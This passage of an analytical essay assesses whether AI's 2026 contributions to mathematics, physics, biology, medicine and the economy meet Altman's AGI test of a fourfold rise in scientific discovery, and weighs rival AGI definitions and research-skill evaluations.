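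The dispute matters less for the value of passing the test than for what happens if AI doesn't pass it. Erdil and Barnett accept that fully automating R&D, and nothing else, would probably add at least a few percentage points to yearly economic growth, which would be enormous for a rich country. A cure for a common cancer would also be worth far more to patients than it would add to economic output.

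### Whether passing would show AGI

If the rate of discovery quadrupled, someone would still have to show that AI was responsible. Narayanan and Kapoor note that R&D investment by the seven largest funders, including the United States and China, rose fourfold between 2000 and 2021, so more money and more people are serious rival explanations.

Even if AI caused a rise in the rate of discovery, that AI might not be general. AlphaFold contributed to a Nobel Prize but can't write a contract or plan a trip. A collection of such tools, one for each major field, might greatly raise the world's rate of discovery without any of them being AGI. Altman's wording in 2025 allowed for this, since he said that an incredible tool that people used would pass the test.

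Still, a fourfold rise across all of science would be some evidence of generality, because research involves many kinds of work. Erdil and Barnett judged that abstract reasoning alone was enough for only six of 14 tasks that medical scientists do, and for only one of the five most important. The others required things like handling tissue samples and directing studies. An AI that removed most of the delays in most fields would probably have to be good at much more than reasoning, though narrow tools and robots might do some of the work.

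A general system could also fail the test. If it cost as much to run as a scientist's salary, using it would be like hiring a few more researchers in a world that already has millions. If it were cheap, it could still lack laboratories, or regulators and universities might be slow to let it work. Because conditions outside a system can make it fail, the test is seriously flawed as a definition of AGI, though not as a measure of whether AI has changed the world.

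A capability definition avoids that problem, because anyone with access to a model can test it without waiting to see its effects in laboratories or the economy. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in the breadth and depth of its mental skills. It adapts tests from human psychology to ten areas of ability, each worth up to ten points. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, and both scored zero for long-term memory storage.

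*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of AGI definitions, rates this definition highly for its established tests and clear human standard, but criticises it for leaving unclear whether a system may rely on people to prompt it. The definition's standard also has little to do with discovery. Most well-educated adults never discover anything new in science, so a system could score 100% without changing the rate of discovery.

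Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, proposed a rival outcome test on the Dwarkesh Podcast in early 2025. According to Tangermann's *Microsoft CEO Admits That AI Is Generating Basically No Value*, he dismissed companies' claims to have reached AGI as "nonsensical benchmark hacking" and said the real benchmark was "the world growing at 10 percent". At that rate, the world economy would double in about seven years, compared with about 23 at 3%.

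Nadella's test has a unit and a threshold, which Altman's lacks, and governments already publish the figures it needs. It also quantifies the kind of change Altman had in mind in March 2024, when he asked whether the economy felt materially different. But passing it would show even less about generality or science. If Erdil and Barnett are right, AI could raise growth to 10% mostly by doing ordinary jobs, while the rate of discovery rose much less than fourfold.

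## What AI had done for science by December 2026

AI did far more for mathematics in 2026 than for any other science. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved in the previous six months, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. The previous record for a single year was four.

At that pace, 64 problems would be solved in a full year, 16 times the record. Fewer than one of these problems was solved in an average year between 1992 and 2025, so the pace is at least 70 times the average. AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* provides a rough check. It uses conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia, was last updated in 2020, and estimates that notable conjectures have a half-life of about 100 years. At that rate, roughly one of 100 open conjectures would be resolved every 17 months, so 32 in six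 months is about 90 times as fast.

All these ratios are extrapolated from one extraordinary half-year. At the same pace, the 68 problems left on the list would run out in only about 13 months. But even if nobody solved another one before next June, the year's total would still be eight times the record.

djbinder ranked the problems by how often papers mention them. This keeps personal taste out of the ranking, but it favours old problems with well-known names, and it counts each one equally however much follows from it. The list also leaves out much of what mathematicians do, such as finding a definition or building a theory that lets others ask better questions. ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) takes another approach, in which language models compare pairs of problems and judge which is more important. AI does well by that standard too. OpenAI's release of 6 October 2026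 alone had apparent proofs for 90 of the 500, according to Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*.

That release contained 372 results from an unreleased model, which had tried about 4,000 problems. OpenAI classed 63% of the results as full solutions and another 27% as solutions of special cases, so the model fully solved about 6% of the problems it tried. Leech and colleagues note that OpenAI had earlier announced a rate of 45%. Within four days, OpenAI withdrew three proofs and repaired 14 others. About 42% of the results came with a complete proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every logical step.

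Leech and colleagues very roughly estimated that the computing for each result cost $100 to $1,000. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, including them raises the cost to about $1,000 to $11,000 per result.

### What the models did and what people did

OpenAI's May 2026 result on the unit-distance problem shows fairly clearly what a model contributed. Paul Erdős asked in 1946 how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Points spaced one unit apart in a row give *n* − 1 such pairs. A square grid does better, because the squared distance between two grid points is a sum of two squares, and some numbers are such sums in several ways, as 65 is both 1 + 64 and 16 + 49. If you shrink the grid so that a distance of √65 becomes one unit, every point far enough from the edge has 16 neighbours at exactly that distance.

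Larger numbers give more neighbours, but the gain is extremely slow. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do essentially better, meaning that the number of pairs would always grow more slowly than *n* to the power 1 + *ε*, for any fixed *ε* above zero. The model found arrangements that break this limit. It used tools from algebraic number theory, which studies extensions of the whole numbers, rather than the geometry most people would have expected.

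The Decoder reported that Will Sawin of Princeton puts the gain at roughly one percent more pairs each time the number of points doubles. This corresponds to growth of about *n* to the power 1.014. The conjecture implied that any such gain had to fade as *n* grew, but this one doesn't. The exact maximum is still unknown, and the best upper limit, from 1984, grows as *n* to the power 4/3.

People chose the problem, because OpenAI was testing the model on a collection of Erdős's questions. But nobody had trained the model specifically for mathematics or directed it at this question in particular. Outside mathematicians then checked the proof and wrote a companion paper explaining it. By August, when OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, the result had already led to further work by others.

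On 18 October, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, which dates from 1991, and they put the proof into Lean the next day. A wave can pile up into a sharp peak at one instant, and the conjecture says, roughly, that such peaks cannot persist, so the wave is smoother when averaged over a short stretch of time. The proof also settles two other central conjectures in every dimension, so a count of solved problems could record it as three. One is Stein's restriction conjecture. The other is the Kakeya conjecture, about how little room you need to turn a needle, which mathematicians had settled in three dimensions only in 2025.

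How much people contributed varies widely. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026), OpenAI said that almost all of the 372 results came from a single agent given a single prompt, but it published the prompts for only ten of them. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reported that in September OpenAI's mathematicians had directed 10,000 agents to show that the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down. Before the announcement, mathematicians circulated rumours about where that proof came from, and OpenAI denied all the allegations. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis with internal Claude models.

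djbinder describes the wave as including problems solved by people with heavy AI help. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps its own list of open problems, requires the core ideas to come unambiguously from AI before it calls a problem "solved by AI". It refused to count one solution because an author said it would be "practically impossible to draw a sharp line" between the human and the AI reasoning. The distinction matters for claims of autonomous discovery, but much less for the rate.

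Even the autonomous proofs draw heavily on human work. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer recognised his favourite trick in OpenAI's solutions to two of the October problems. The trick replaces a geometric space with an object from ergodic theory, which studies the long-run behaviour of moving systems. Sauer said the two problems "could not be farther apart" and called the solutions "deeply creative". A model with knowledge of the whole literature can apparently apply a specialist's method to problems where the specialist never considered using it.

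The latest result came too late for djbinder's count. On 5 December OpenAI released a disproof of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. The conjecture said that if a space can be matched continuously, point for point, with a four-dimensional sphere, it can also be matched smoothly, without corners or creases. Lean accepted a proof that at least one counterexample exists. According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026), the accompanying papers also argue that there are infinitely many counterexamples, which the Lean proof does not cover.

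### Understanding and using the results

People still have to understand these results. OpenAI itself described the manuscripts it released with the local smoothing proof as "a form of raw research data" in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, and asked outside experts to organise groups to study them. The *Open Letter about the Mathathon* (2026), which opposed a Caltech event where people would attack open problems by prompting AI, accuses AI companies of taking the prestige of new theorems and leaving unpaid mathematicians to verify and explain them. The number of results alone makes this a serious complaint. One submitter would have needed more than 15 years to post the 372 October results on arXiv, which had introduced a limit of two papers a month five days earlier.

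The computer scientist Scott Aaronson knew of no direct practical use for any of the October results. One of them was a method for computing the Fourier transform, a calculation used throughout signal processing, but it is so slightly faster than existing methods that he did not expect anyone to deploy it soon. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), he still had "no doubt" that people who understood the new ideas could do all sorts of things with them, some of practical value. This is plausible given the history of mathematics, but people would first have to understand the ideas, and that is likely to be the next limit on progress.

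### Physics, biology and medicine

Mathematics suits AI unusually well because proofs are right or wrong and a model can practise on endless synthetic problems, advantages that cancer research lacks. Gary Marcus applauded the ten August results but warned that they do not prove a general ability to reason about science, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances*. The University of Michigan institute behind the *Scientific Challenge Atlas* likewise sees "flashes of AI's potential in Mathematics" but says other fields are still working out what AI can do for them.

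The closest results are in theoretical physics. In February 2026 OpenAI published a physics result that fitted a pattern Anthropic (2026) summed up as "humans identify the problem, models simplify and generalize". By October OpenAI had announced a proof that quantum chromodynamics exists as a mathematically consistent theory. Physicists already relied on this theory, which describes the force that holds atomic nuclei together. The proof gives it a firmer mathematical basis and required no laboratory measurements.

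In biology, Anthropic said in September that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists adapted for editing genes. That is about 20,000 agent-hours, or ten years of full-time work for one person. But as of early October nobody knew what the system does. Finding out generally takes experiments with real molecules, though a database search can suggest where to look.

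Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, disputed who had made the discovery first. He called it "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude, according to CNN's *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026). He did not allege deliberate copying. He thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic told The New York Times that it does not train Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team cannot read them.

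Both accounts could be true, since two groups searching similar databases can find the same thing. But if the Copenhagen team already had the result, the agents added little to scientific knowledge, however quickly they worked, beyond getting the result published sooner.

Medicine shows the delays most clearly. On 9 September Insilico Medicine gave rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring that it found with AI, to the first patient in a Phase 3 trial. Phase 3 is the large final round of testing before a company applies for approval. Insilico calls this the first Phase 3 trial of a drug from generative AI (*Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3*, 2026). The drug could still fail, but the lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if all goes well, so patients might get it in late 2029 or 2030.

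### How well models do research

Two tests of research skill from autumn 2026 led to different conclusions. In *TasteVal* (October 2026), Jaffe and Sherburn gave models eight open-ended problems in AI research. Each model designed experiments and drew conclusions, but the same coding agent ran all the experiments so that differences in programming skill would not affect the results. Claude Opus 5.5 used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task by any of 24 recruited experts.

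This comparison is demanding because the model had to beat the best human on every task, not the average one. Efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025. If that trend was steady, models first matched the best experts less than four months before Opus 5.5.

Epoch AI tested something closer to a whole job, using tasks from its own work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), it found that none of six recent models met its standard for employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% against that standard and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, though two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and struggled to identify the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work.

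The two results are compatible. TasteVal measures one part of research, choosing the next experiment, in settings where experiments are cheap and a computer can run them all. Epoch's staff also judged whether a piece of work was worth reading. Reusing ideas is less of a handicap in mathematics, where applying a known method to an unexpected problem can produce a new theorem, as Sauer found. Being unable to tell good work from bad is probably more damaging, because a laboratory can lose months pursuing the wrong finding.

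### The economy

Altman had wanted the economy to feel materially different. The US economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, which is fast for a rich country, according to Axios's *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (2026). But the government had raised its earlier estimate partly because of consumer spending and business investment in the AI build-out. Data-centre construction adds to output whether or not the computers are ever used to make a scientific discovery.

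Output per hour is a better measure of the effects of new technology. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November that it was 2.1% higher in nonfarm businesses than a year earlier. That growth rate was at the low end of its range over the past two years and barely above the long-run average of about 1.9%. It also combines the effects of better science with other influences, including new equipment, office workers using chatbots and changes in which industries are growing.

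In any case, these advances came too late to have much effect on the quarter's figures. The quarter ended on 30 September, before most of the mathematical results described here appeared, and rentosertib was years from sale. If the science of 2026 did transform the economy, the change would show up in later figures.

### Altman's readings in 2026

In an August interview for *Inside OpenAI's Reboot* (2026), a TIME article by Alex Heath, Altman described people's use of Astra to find new knowledge as AGI-like. OpenAI had not yet released Astra to the public. His remark resembles the half of his 2025 test that concerns a tool that people use, but it does not include the fourfold rise in the world's discoveries. He also expected that by the end of the year OpenAI would have an internal system he would call AGI, though eight months earlier he had suggested that AGI had already arrived.

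OpenAI released Astra on 3 September and said AGI may have arrived or be imminent. Ben Goertzel, who worked on AGI long before companies took up the term, told Musser in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that Astra did only what he could do himself, though faster, and that it lacked a creative spark. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, objected that a truly intelligent system would learn far more from far less reading and computing power.

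Goertzel's first point is hard to apply to the mathematics, since people had tried and failed for decades to solve some of those problems. His experience with his own work is still useful evidence, though greater speed alone could satisfy Altman's 2024 remark. Bach applies a different standard, which a system could fail while solving every problem on djbinder's list.

In October Altman discussed mathematics and large teams of agents with John Collison, a co-founder of the payments company Stripe. The summary of their episode, Cheeky Pint (2026), *Why Sam Altman is against a single superintelligence*, mentions OpenAI's internal experiments on problems such as Navier–Stokes. Altman admitted that his field had not done "a great job" of explaining why AI's potential benefits justify its dangers. He imagined how the public hears the promise of medical discoveries: "You say the model's going to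 cure cancer, someday. Maybe it will."

He went much further in a podcast interview on 6 December, saying that with AI one year of scientific work could rival 100 to 1,000 years of progress, according to EconoTimes' *Sam Altman Says AI Could Compress Scientific Progress*. Teams of up to 10,000 agents would work on hard problems in parallel. He presented this as a possibility and said that computing power was the main constraint, which more data centres could ease. The low end of his range is 25 times the fourfold rise he had named in 2025.

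Altman also gave reasons to doubt that all of science could move that fast. He said a drug candidate that AI found within weeks would still have to go through trials, manufacturing and regulatory approval. Institutions might also absorb advances more slowly than machines produce them. His figure could conceivably describe how quickly AI generates proofs and hypotheses, but not how soon patients get new treatments.
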